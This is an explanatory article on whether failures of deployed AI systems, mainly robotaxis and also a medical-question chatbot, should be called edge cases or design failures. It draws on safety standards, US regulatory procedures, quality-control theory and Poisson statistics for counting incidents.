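# Edge Case or Design Failure? How Failures of Deployed AI Systems Are Classified

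## What do "edge case" and "design failure" mean?

Companies now deploy AI systems whose mistakes can hurt people, such as driverless taxis, driver-assistance features and chatbots that answer medical questions. When such a system fails, people tend to call the event either an edge case or a design failure. An edge case is a situation that is rare, extreme or under-represented in the data engineers used to build the system. A design failure, short for design-inherent failure, has a cause that every copy of the system shares, so it recurs whenever the triggering condition returns. Developers often use the first description and investigators the second, and the choice affects what the developer has to repair and who pays for it.

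In an invented incident, a man carries a large wall mirror across a city street at dusk, holding it in front of him so that only his fingers and shoes show. A driverless taxi approaches. The mirror is tilted slightly and reflects empty road, so the taxi keeps its speed until it hits the glass, and the man breaks a wrist.

The company points out that in 50 million miles its cars had never encountered a person walking behind a mirror. An investigator finds that the obstacle-detection software cannot tell a reflected road from a real one. All 3,000 of the company's taxis run that software, so any of them would have hit the man.

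Both accounts can be entirely true, since the company described the situation and the investigator described the cause. But they lead to different predictions. An engineer who knew only the situation would expect trouble the next time someone moves a mirror. An engineer who knew the cause would also expect it in front of a polished tanker truck or a glass-fronted building, neither of which is rare.

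If one car makes a mistake, the company's other cars can make it too, because of how companies build and distribute the software. Engineers first gather training data, which are recorded or simulated examples such as camera images with the pedestrians marked. An algorithm then adjusts a very large set of numbers until the program gives the right answers on those examples, and the result is a trained model. The company combines its models with hand-written code into a software release, a fixed version that it installs across its fleet, meaning all the vehicles it operates, so every car has the same blind spots. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, used this fact to argue against the habit of treating software failures as independent accidents.

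### Four senses of "edge case"

"Design failure" has a fairly stable meaning, but "edge case" does not. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) surveyed methods for finding edge cases and found no unified definition of the term. At least four senses are in use, and a situation can be an edge case in one sense but not in the others.

In everyday use, an edge case is a situation that rarely occurs. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew the example of a pedestrian with a disco ball. In 2019, Koopman, Kane and Black defined an edge case more carefully as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. They count a situation as "rare" if designers have missed it even though it happens often enough to cause problems for a full-size fleet. A United Nations working group on vehicle rules used almost the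 same words in a draft, which Connected Automated Driving's *Padlet Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) reproduces. Fleet size matters because an event that a car meets once in a million miles will happen about twice a week in a fleet that drives two million miles a week. Koopman, Kane and Black acknowledge that, under their definition, a situation stops being an edge case once engineers have found and handled it.

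Standards bodies have preferred a sense closer to the literal meaning of "edge", an extreme value of some variable. The British Standards Institution's *Edge case* (2022) defines the term as a "rare but plausible independent parameter value within a scenario". Exceptionally poor visibility would be an example. In this sense, how extreme the value is matters more than how often it occurs.

Some cases are new combinations of ordinary conditions. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) reserves a separate term for these, though Rahmani and colleagues found that authors use "edge case" and "corner case" interchangeably. Their example combines moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking, each of which is routine. Koopman, Kane and Black would call such a combination an edge case only if it affects the system in some new way. If the car copes without special design work, they would consider the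 combination merely unusual.

Combinations can also change what a thing means. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares two people, each with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. One is a pedestrian leaning on a fixed post, and a driver should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and then drive on. The other is a road worker holding a portable sign, and a driver should stay stopped until the worker turns it round to "slow". Any decent set of training data contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may contain very few examples that show the difference between these two situations.

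That leads to the fourth sense, absence from the training data. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give it a mathematical form. Let D be the set of training examples, each of them an observation x (a camera image, say) with a label y that identifies its contents. Let P be the distribution of those examples, so that P(x, y) is high where D has many similar examples and close to zero where it has almost none. A new observation with its label is then a corner case if and only if

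P(x, y) ≈ 0.

They divide these cases into those where an unfamiliar kind of object appears in a familiar scene and those where familiar objects appear under a change that affects the whole image, such as fog. They wanted a test of this kind partly because lists of examples depend on who writes them. An earlier taxonomy classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had self-driving systems that worked only in traffic jams.

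The fourth sense does not depend on how often something occurs in the world. Electric scooters were new to every model when they first appeared on the streets, but they soon stopped being rare. This sense also requires different evidence. Anyone with a traffic camera can estimate how often people carry mirrors across a road, but only the developer can count the mirrors in its training data.

### Why Koopman's definition removes the excuse

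Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, has moved from the first sense to the fourth. He now defines edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it. In a 2026 talk, *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, he called people's sense of what is rare or extreme "irrelevant". By his definition, a high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car that was kept away from construction zones in training. Tech Brew's article did not count robotaxi incidents around school buses as edge cases because school buses are common. Under Koopman's definition, whether they are edge cases depends on how well the training covered such situations.

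He concludes from this definition that every mistake by an automated vehicle is an edge case from the vehicle's side, unless an equipment defect, such as a broken sensor, caused it. If the vehicle made a mistake, its training for that situation was insufficient, which is what he means by "edge case".

This is somewhat circular, because the mistake itself is treated as proof of under-training, so no mistake could count against the claim. The claim is probably also too broad. Schmidt and colleagues treat as a separate category risky situations that the data do contain, such as a pedestrian jumping out from behind a parked car, where the difficulty is how to behave rather than a gap in the data. A software release also includes hand-written code, and a programming error can cause a crash even on a thoroughly recorded street. Koopman expects objections and attributes them to doubts about whether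 better training is possible, but this does not address programming errors.

Even so, the definition addresses his complaint that companies use "edge case" as a "deflection excuse" when an embarrassing video appears. The excuse assumes that if a failure was rare, nobody could have prepared for it, and so the product is fine. But if every mistake is an edge case, the label cannot pick out the forgivable ones. It means instead that the training data had a gap, which is a result of how the company built the product and is present in every copy. Koopman had come close to this with Kane and Black in 2019, when they wrote that an edge case "unexpectedly activates a requirements, design, or implementation defect in the system". A company that uses the term in either sense is admitting to a design failure, even if it doesn't mean to.

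Whether the company should have closed the gap sooner is still a fair question, and Koopman treats it as a separate one. Rarity is relevant to that question, because a walking mirror is much harder to foresee than rain. But rarity is a poor guide to how bad the outcome will be, and it is even less reassuring if there are very many different rare events, which is the long-tail argument.

### What hangs on the label

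After the mirror incident, the company has roughly five options. It can patch the hand-written code, perhaps with a rule that slows the car when it detects a pair of shoes but no person above them. It can retrain the model with pictures of mirrors. It can redesign the system, for example by adding a second, independent way of detecting obstacles. It can restrict use by keeping the cars off certain streets or parking them at dusk, or it can withdraw the cars entirely.

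People who think of the event as an edge case tend to stop at the first two, because a narrow problem seems to need only a narrow repair. Under Schmidt and colleagues' definition, the event even stops being a corner case once mirror pictures are added to the data, since the new examples raise P(x, y) above zero. But the car may still hit the next mirror. Koopman warns that retraining sometimes fails to change the behavior, and that the supply of further edge cases is effectively infinite. Someone who starts from the cause will ask what else a reflection can hide, and may conclude that no number of mirror pictures is enough.

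The label also affects who pays. In the United States, a manufacturer that recalls a vehicle over a safety defect must cover the cost of the repair or provide a replacement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). For software, the repair may be an over-the-air update, which is cheap to deliver. Restriction and withdrawal cost an operator its fares. If nobody establishes a defect, the duty to repair does not arise, and the man with the broken wrist has to rely on insurance or on a court, which will apply its own legal tests.

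### Who decides: NHTSA and the NTSB

*Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the procedure used by its publisher, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the US. Staff first screen complaints, manufacturers' reports and crash data, and rate each possible defect by severity and frequency. In the generic version of their rating grid, a hazard that can kill with little or no warning gets the middle of three ratings at the lowest frequency level and the top rating at every higher level, so a dangerous fault does not get the lowest rating just because it is rare.

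To calculate a frequency, the staff must decide which incidents to count together. They look for a "common fault condition", meaning that the part, the way it failed and the circumstances are the same or similar. The two descriptions of the mirror incident therefore give different counts. There has been one incident involving "a person behind a mirror", but there may have been dozens involving "a large reflective surface".

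The formal steps then run as follows, with the target times from NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*:

- **Preliminary evaluation** (eight months). Investigators request technical documents and incident records from the manufacturer and judge whether they support a finding of unreasonable risk.
- **Engineering analysis** (18 months). If the first stage leaves questions open, investigators run tests and inspections, and may question other manufacturers for comparison.
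- **Recall.** The manufacturer notifies NHTSA of a safety defect and offers owners a free remedy. If it holds back, NHTSA can send a letter requesting a recall and, in the end, order one.
- **Recall query** (eight months). NHTSA investigates whether the manufacturer notified owners properly and whether the remedy was adequate.

No fixed number of complaints triggers an investigation, and most recalls happen without one. In 2019, NHTSA processed 966 recalls and opened 37 new investigations. By law, a manufacturer must report a defect within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, about it. In practice, the developer is usually the first to classify its own failure.

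The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent federal agency that determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can choose to conduct its own investigation of a robotaxi incident that NHTSA is also investigating. But it cannot order a recall, and the Congressional Research Service notes in *The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* that the agency cannot require anyone to follow its recommendations. The cars can therefore stay on the road even if the NTSB finds that their design caused a failure.

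### Closed freeway lanes

A 2026 dispute over Waymo's robotaxis illustrates both descriptions. In June, the company recalled its cars over a software problem that could send them into closed construction zones at speed (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. The department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite corrective actions, including three cars that entered one closure on Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, although the California order did not require this (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series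 Of Incidents*).

Days later, Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes. The company attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" and was still developing a remedy, according to the summary in *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, an entry on the incident-tracking site The Machine Record.

A problem can be both "recurring" and "unusual". Closed lanes may make up a tiny share of freeway miles, and the cars may still drive into them repeatedly. By filing a recall, Waymo also accepted that the problem lay in its software rather than in a single car. It is harder to tell whether the incidents behind the June and November recalls had the same cause. A car can enter a closed lane because its software missed a sign at the ramp or misjudged a row of cones a mile later, and fixing one fault would not fix the other.

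## Can software fail at random?

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety-related electronics, divides failures into two kinds. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded, as when a solder joint cracks after years of vibration. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", according to the definition quoted in *Systematic and random error in systems* (Morgan, 2018). Only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or something similar can eliminate it. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?* describes a systematic failure mode in almost exactly the sense of "design failure", as a weakness in all products of a type, such as a 3-volt capacitor in a circuit that needed a 5-volt one.

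According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committees counted only random failures when they calculated failure rates, because they reasoned that a change could fix a systematic fault permanently. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), or ISO 26262, adapts IEC 61508 to cars and keeps the division between random and systematic failures.

Both standards limit random failures to hardware, so they class every software failure as systematic. Some hardware failures are also hard to classify. Morgan thought the definition of a random failure was incomplete and gave the example of stray photons, which can flip a bit in memory at random even though no part has worn out.

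### Fixed faults, random arrivals

*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that statistics can have a place in judging software even if software cannot fail at random. A conventional program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the inputs may arrive at random.

Let F be the set of inputs on which a software release fails, and let Q(x) be the probability that the next input is x. The probability that the next input causes a failure is then

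p = Σ Q(x), summed over every x in F.

Because F depends on the software and Q on the streets, p can rise even if a company leaves its code alone, for instance when it moves its cars to a city with more glass-fronted buildings. The ILO Encyclopaedia notes that some systematic faults cause a failure only under a particular combination of inputs or a particular environmental condition, so a fault can lie dormant for years.

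In these terms, "edge case" means that the inputs in F are improbable, and "design failure" means that F is the same in every car, so one incident can be both. A patched program has a different F, so the same chapter on IEC 61508 treats changed software as a new item rather than a repaired one. Failure-free miles driven on the old release are therefore weaker evidence about the new one.

### Hazards without a fault

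ISO 26262 assumes that a car is safe if it does what its specification requires. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in traffic jams. The paper gives an example of what this assumption leaves out. If no requirement covers potholes, driving into one at full speed is not a malfunction, and engineers who follow the standard will not look for a way to prevent it.

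ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, addresses this gap: hazardous behavior by systems that have none of the faults that ISO 26262 covers. For example, the software may misperceive a scene or make a decision that people do not expect. The underlying shortcoming is called a functional insufficiency, a term that NHTSA also uses, and it may lie in the system's performance or its specification. A draft of the standard (ISO, 2021) gives the example of a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification has gaps.

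The insufficiency causes a hazard only when a triggering condition occurs. In the mirror incident, the mirror is the triggering condition and the software's inability to recognize reflections is the insufficiency.

ISO acknowledged that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but kept the two separate because insufficiencies call for different measures, such as changing the sensors, restricting where the function may operate, or handing control to someone else. Some faults fall partly under each standard. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a taxonomy of faults in outward-facing sensors, includes a cracked lens (a hardware fault) that lets moisture (an environmental condition) condense inside.

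ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios into four areas, by whether engineers know about them and whether they are safe. Ansys' *What is SOTIF* explains that most of the effort goes into finding unknown unsafe scenarios. According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the aim is a system that behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet unknown unsafe ones.

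For the taxi company, the incident turned a person behind a mirror from an unknown, unsafe scenario into a known, unsafe one, although the code had not changed. When a company says "we had never encountered this", it is describing its own knowledge, which may excuse the first incident but not a repeat of it.

### Errors that a requirement allows

The idea that engineers should remove every error they find is harder to apply to trained models. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a car detect any pedestrian within 50 meters and locate that person to within one meter. No current perception system can meet this requirement every time, and intensive testing will always reveal violations. They conclude that ISO 26262's practice of resolving every identified error does not suit perception.

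ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts and extends both car standards for AI. It applies to models that make predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". Nolte, Salem and colleagues, in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025), find this definition more useful than the very broad one in the EU's AI Act. ISO/PAS 8800 covers inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. It proposes a causal model that traces an AI system's functional insufficiencies to their sources, and uses the model to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. It also addresses training data, and monitoring and retraining after release. In February 2026, ISO marked the document for revision.

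The general standard, IEC 61508, is also being revised. The draft third edition that BSI published applies without additions to one class of AI software, and to a second class only with extra requirements from another document.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a camera system that detects stop signs. He started from the number of signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles. Since the camera photographs each sign many times as the car approaches, he then considered how many of those frames the car needs to stop comfortably. The resulting requirement is to detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames that show one within 80 meters. One missed frame is therefore not a failure, because the camera photographs the sign again a moment later.

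But the 95% figure does not show which frames the model misses. Scattered misses would do little harm. However, a model that found 19 of 20 signs in every frame where they appeared, and never found the twentieth, perhaps because of a sticker on it, would also score about 95%. Hawkins's original limit on missed signs would rule out that model, but the frame count alone would not.

Nolte and colleagues warn against blaming AI for all of this difficulty, because much of it comes from the open world. A car that ran entirely on hand-written rules would still meet situations its designers had not foreseen.

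### Common and special causes

Factory statisticians instead classified variation by its cause. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, observed in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931) that even a well-run process produces items that vary. W. Edwards Deming, who spread Shewhart's ideas among managers, used the terms "common causes" and "special causes" in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). Common causes, such as the design of a machine or the usual quality of the steel, are part of the process and affect everything it produces. A special cause is unusual, such as a broken tool. A process with only common causes is stable, so anyone with past data can predict the range of its output, though not the next item exactly.

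Shewhart told them apart with the control chart, which plots results against limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Suppose a robotaxi fleet makes an average of nine needless hard stops a week, each independent of the others. The standard deviation is the square root of nine, or three, so the limits are 0 and 18. A stable fleet would have a week with 14 or more hard stops about four times a year, though such a week may alarm a manager.

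Deming warned managers against two errors. The first is treating ordinary variation as if it had a special cause, which leads to what he called tampering, adjusting a stable process after each bad result. The second is treating a special cause, such as a broken tool, as ordinary variation, which leaves the problem in place.

W. Edwards Deming demonstrated tampering by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. The marbles scatter around the point below the funnel, and the scatter gets worse if the experimenter moves the funnel after each drop to compensate for the last miss. Let e₁ be the first marble's random error. The experimenter shifts the funnel by −e₁, so the second marble lands at e₂ − e₁. The errors are independent and have the same variance, σ², so the variance of the result is 2σ², twice what it would be if the funnel had stayed still.

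### When is a patch tampering?

In Deming's funnel experiment, moving the funnel after each drop to correct for the marble's last error scatters the marbles more widely. A company that patches its software after every incident may be making the same mistake. But the marble's random error doesn't carry over to the next drop, whereas a software fault stays in every copy until someone removes it. If a company's driverless taxis reliably hit mirrors, a patch that makes them stop for mirrors is a lasting improvement, even if a narrow one.

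Patching becomes tampering when the incident was a chance result and the patch changes something that other situations depend on. For example, a car might brake when its software's confidence in an obstacle passes a threshold. The car stops needlessly for a plastic bag, so engineers raise the threshold. A month later it brakes late for a cyclist whose score fell just short, so they lower it again. Neither change makes the software better at telling bags from cyclists. Retraining carries a similar risk because the model uses the same set of numbers for every scene, so training on new examples can change its response to old ones.

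Engineers can check whether a failure was due to chance by replaying the incident in simulation, perhaps 100 times with small changes in light and position. If the old release fails almost every time, the failure has a persistent cause that the patch can remove. If it fails only twice, and does about as badly in ordinary scenes, the detector is mediocre in general and the incident was bad luck. Running the new release on a large set of other scenes then shows whether the patch made it worse in those.

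Every patch can also work while the total number of incidents barely falls, because so many other triggers remain. The company is then making Deming's first error if it explains each incident separately when the process keeps producing them at a steady rate, although the patches aren't tampering, since they make nothing worse.

### Component failures and system accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished component failure accidents from system accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow a sequence designers had anticipated, as when a brake line bursts and the car cannot stop. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way nobody had anticipated, even if each would have been minor alone.

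Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, and a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so operators believed the valve had closed while coolant kept escaping.

Perrow attributed such accidents to complex interactions between a system's parts and to tight coupling, which lets trouble spread before anyone can intervene. He called them "normal" because a system with both properties will eventually have one, not because they are frequent. Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP, also covers accidents in which no part failed.

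The exact sequence of events in a system accident will probably never happen again, so the term "edge case" can seem to fit. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights in one district. Hundreds of robotaxis send requests for advice to remote staff at the same moment, and block a fire engine while they wait. The operator could truthfully call the power cut exceptional and write a rule for dark traffic lights, but the cars would still all depend on one queue, which a flood or the end of a football match could also overload.

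### How wide is the failure, and where is its cause?

Under IEC 61508, the mirror incident and a crash caused by one mistyped character are both systematic failures. Since every software failure is systematic under this standard, a developer and an investigator cannot settle an argument by asking whether a failure was systematic or random.

It is more useful to ask how wide the failure class is, meaning the set of incidents that count as the same failure. A class that covers every large reflection may have a total probability hundreds of times higher than one that covers only people behind mirrors. Investigators also need to know the level of the cause, because it determines what has to change and which other vehicles have the same problem. The mirror incident could have been caused at any of the levels below.

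| Level | Possible cause | What would remove it | Where else it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written code | A filter discards the mirror's frame as sensor noise | Editing the filter | Cars with that release |
| One trained model | This training run happened to learn little about reflections | Training the model again | Cars with that model |
| Training method | People who labeled the images marked reflected road as road | New labels or a new training objective | Every model trained on those labels |
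| Sensors and architecture | No sensor reliably measures the distance to glass | Another kind of sensor | Every vehicle with that layout, including other companies' |
| Organization | Test drivers reported reflections, but nobody could delay the release | New authority over releases | The company's other products |

Whether a cause counts as common or special also depends on the level of analysis. If incidents jump the day after an update, Deming would look for a special cause, and engineers can reverse the update even though every car received it. If every third update is followed by such a jump, the cause is common and lies in how the company tests its releases.

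In a system's architecture, the main danger is that backups fail together. ISO 26262 calls it a common cause failure when one event or root cause disables two or more elements of a system. This is unrelated to Deming's use of "common cause". In an example from Werling and colleagues, a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. Over 1,000 encounters, one sensor misses no pedestrians, another misses one and the third misses two. If the misses are independent, which Werling and colleagues assume only as a first step, at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian in about 1.1 of every 100,000 encounters.

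Now suppose one encounter in 10,000 has some feature, such as a tilted mirror, that defeats two sensors at once. The vote would fail about ten times as often. The 1,000 test encounters would probably include none with that feature, so engineers would learn very little from the good test result about the most common way the system fails.

Engineers can locate a cause by changing one level and holding the others fixed. For example, they might retrain the model on the same data from a different random starting point. If the failure disappears, the cause was probably specific to that one trained model. If it recurs in ten such runs, the cause is more likely to be the data, the method or the sensors. A failure can also have causes at more than one level. A bad filter explains why the taxi hit the mirror, and weak testing may explain why the filter was deployed.

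### A chatbot that is wrong one time in fifty

Language models seem to be a counterexample, because their software uses random numbers. A model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a sampler then draws one at random. Someone can ask a chatbot for the maximum dose of a medicine, get a dangerous answer, ask again in the same words and get a safe one. So a program that fails on an input won't always fail on it again, at least if "input" means the user's question.

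Although each answer is drawn at random, the system's design determines how often dangerous answers occur. As long as the developer does not change the model, its instructions or its settings, the same question produces the same distribution of answers. If 2% of those answers are dangerous, every user who asks the question faces the same 2% risk, and 100,000 users will receive about 2,000 dangerous answers. An engineer who recorded the random numbers used to generate those answers could reproduce each one.

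Developers can reduce that 2% by lowering a setting called temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose that the answer depends on a single token and that the right one has a probability of 98% at T = 1, or odds of 49 to 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds to 2,401 to 1, which cuts the error rate from 2% to about 0.04%. But if the model gives the wrong token a probability of 60%, reducing the randomness in the same way raises the error rate to about 69%. In that case the fault lies in the trained model or in how the developer trained it.

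Sampling also makes it easy to tamper with a system, adjusting it in response to chance variation, without noticing. A developer sees the dangerous answer, rewords the chatbot's instructions, asks again and gets a safe reply, but the old instructions would also have produced a safe reply 98 times out of 100.

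## How many repeats show a pattern?

Suppose two of a company's driverless taxis hit reflective surfaces in the same year. The company may call this a coincidence, while an investigator suspects a shared flaw. Replaying both incidents in the company's simulator might show who is right, but outsiders usually have only a list of incidents, so they have to judge from the counts whether a failure recurs more often than chance would explain.

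### Rare, independent events

Statisticians usually start with the Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. The rate is per unit of exposure, meaning opportunities to fail, such as miles driven or prompts answered. If a fleet has r incidents per mile on average and drives n miles, the expected number of incidents is λ = rn, and the probability of exactly k incidents is

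P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! counts as 1). A fleet that averages two incidents a year will have none in about one year out of seven. It will have four or more about equally often, even if neither the cars nor the streets have changed.

In practice λ is unknown, so analysts use the count to estimate a range of plausible values. The lower limit of the exact 95% interval is the λ at which a count at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. The upper limit is the λ at which a count at least as low has a 2.5% probability. Two incidents give an interval from 0.24 to 7.2, and four give 1.1 to 10.2. Dividing these limits by the exposure converts them to rates.

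Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety data for European regulators, gives intervals of this kind for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. This driver-assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes while a human supervises. In the second quarter of 2024, cars using FSD had two crashes that set off an airbag or similar restraint in 14.3 million miles on North American arterial roads. That is 0.14 per million miles, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.51. From January to October 2025, they had 29 such crashes in 201 million miles. The rate was again 0.14, but the interval narrowed to between 0.10 and 0.21.

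### What a clean record proves

If a system has not failed at all, its estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with probability p. The probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 1,000 test prompts, it may still give them to as many as 0.3% of prompts, or 3,000 in every million.

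Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by the human rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

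Estimating the death rate takes even longer than putting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to observe 96 deaths to know the rate to within 20%. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Commercial fleets have since driven much farther, and Fortune (2026) put Waymo's total at more than 127 million miles in February. Even with no deaths, that distance would only have shown that the death rate was below about 2.4 per 100 million miles, a limit more than twice the human rate. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles can be enough to draw some conclusions about the injury rate.

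Tesla reported that cars using FSD had no airbag crashes in 3.4 million miles on arterial roads in the first quarter of 2024, and gave an upper limit of 1.08 crashes per million miles. (The limit is 3.7/n rather than 3/n because a two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% in the upper tail.) Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features had 0.59 airbag crashes per million miles on those roads. FSD's record was therefore compatible with a crash rate nearly twice that of manual driving.

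### Forty incidents in 200 classes

An investigator sorts a robotaxi fleet's 40 incidents from one year into 200 failure classes, such as "large reflective surface" or "cyclist riding the wrong way". If the cars encounter every class equally often and are equally likely to fail in each, each class should have 0.2 incidents on average. The Poisson formula then gives the numbers below.

| Incidents in a class | Probability for any one class | Classes expected out of 200 |
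|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 164 |
| Two or more | 1.75% | 3.5 |
| Three or more | 0.11% | 0.23 |
| Four or more | 0.006% | 0.011 |

With 200 classes, three or four will probably contain two or more incidents by chance alone, even though the probability for any single class, such as reflective surfaces, is only 1.75%. Two incidents in one class are therefore weak evidence of a pattern. Four are much stronger evidence, because chance would produce a class with that many anywhere on the list in only about one year in 90.

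The strength of the evidence also depends on how common serious flaws are. Suppose that one class in 200 has a flaw that causes an average of three incidents a year, while the other classes average 0.2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a class has the flaw is about 6% after two incidents in a year, 51% after three and 94% after four. If such flaws were ten times as common, two incidents would be enough to justify a serious investigation.

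### Redrawing the class

The investigator also chose the 200 classes, and different classes would have changed the answer. Suppose the four incidents with reflective surfaces involved one mirror, one polished tanker truck and two glass-fronted buildings.

The company might prefer narrower classes. If it splits every class into four, there are 800 classes with 0.05 incidents expected in each. The mirror and the tanker truck are now isolated events, and only the two buildings still share a class. Someone else might merge the original classes in groups of ten, so that reflections join low sun, fog and other things that confuse cameras. That makes 20 classes with two incidents expected in each. Suppose the other nine classes merged with reflections add only one incident, so the merged class has five.

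| Class | Number of classes | Expected in each | Observed | Classes expected to have at least that many by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass-fronted building | 800 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.97 |
| Large reflective surface | 200 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.011 |
| Anything that confuses cameras | 20 | 2 | 5 | 1.05 |

The pattern disappears when classes are so narrow that they separate incidents with the same cause, or so wide that they mix those incidents with others that have different causes.

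Widening a class can also reveal a pattern. Suppose three related classes have two incidents each, too few for any of them to stand out. If the incidents share a cause, all six belong in one class, where chance would produce 0.6 on average. If the investigator had merged all the classes in threes beforehand, the probability that any merged class would contain six or more incidents by chance would be about 0.3%.

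Choosing how to group incidents after seeing the data is risky. A company can make almost any failure look unique by describing it in enough detail, and a critic can find a pattern by describing incidents loosely. Even an honest investigator may try several groupings and keep the most striking one. If 50 groupings seem equally sensible and each has 200 classes, the expected number of classes with four or more incidents rises from 0.011 for one grouping to about 0.57 across all 50.

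Investigators can avoid this problem by defining the class from the suspected cause after the first incident, and then counting only later incidents. This leaves one class instead of 200, so the 1.75% in the first table is the right probability for two further incidents. The probability of three is about 0.1%. Regulators are already in this situation when they test a repair, because the recall has defined the failure.

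Investigators can only sort failures into classes that the records support. Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a language model to extract information from 970 crash reports that companies had filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles. The reports scored an average of 0.97 out of 1 on broad context but only 0.48 on details of how the vehicles had interacted. The largest class, at 27%, was crashes in which someone ran into the back of a stopped autonomous vehicle. Investigators might blame these crashes on inattentive human drivers or on autonomous vehicles that stop unexpectedly, but they cannot tell which is right from a report that lacks details of the interaction. Counting by company name would also have split Zoox's 142 reports into two groups, because some had a comma before "Inc".

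### Missing miles and missing incidents

The example with 40 incidents assumed equal exposure to every class. If the cars instead pass large reflective surfaces ten times as often as they encounter the average trigger, the expected number of incidents is two rather than 0.2, and four or more would occur about 14% of the time. The software might handle reflections no worse than anything else on the list.

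Uneven recording has the same effect. If a city installs enforcement cameras on its bus lanes, an investigator may learn of every robotaxi that strays into one, but of only one in ten failures elsewhere. Bus lanes will then appear to have ten times as many failures as other places, even if the true rates are equal. The footage of each incident and the number of incidents per bus lane are still good evidence, but the investigator can't compare that number with the numbers for classes of failure that nobody films.

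Under-reporting does less harm when it affects every class of incident equally. If companies report half of the incidents in each class, the counts halve and the intervals become relatively wider, but comparisons between classes remain fair. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers is harder because a robotaxi records its own minor crashes, while many drivers never report theirs. Kalra and Paddock cited estimates that including unreported crashes would raise the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 300 crashes per 100 million miles would look worse than human drivers by the lower figure and better by the higher one.

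Incidents also have to be independent. If a power cut strands 30 taxis on one evening, those 30 incidents count as one occasion. The taxis may well share a design failure, but the evidence for it has to come from an analysis of that evening, because the number of incidents mostly reflects how many taxis were on the road.

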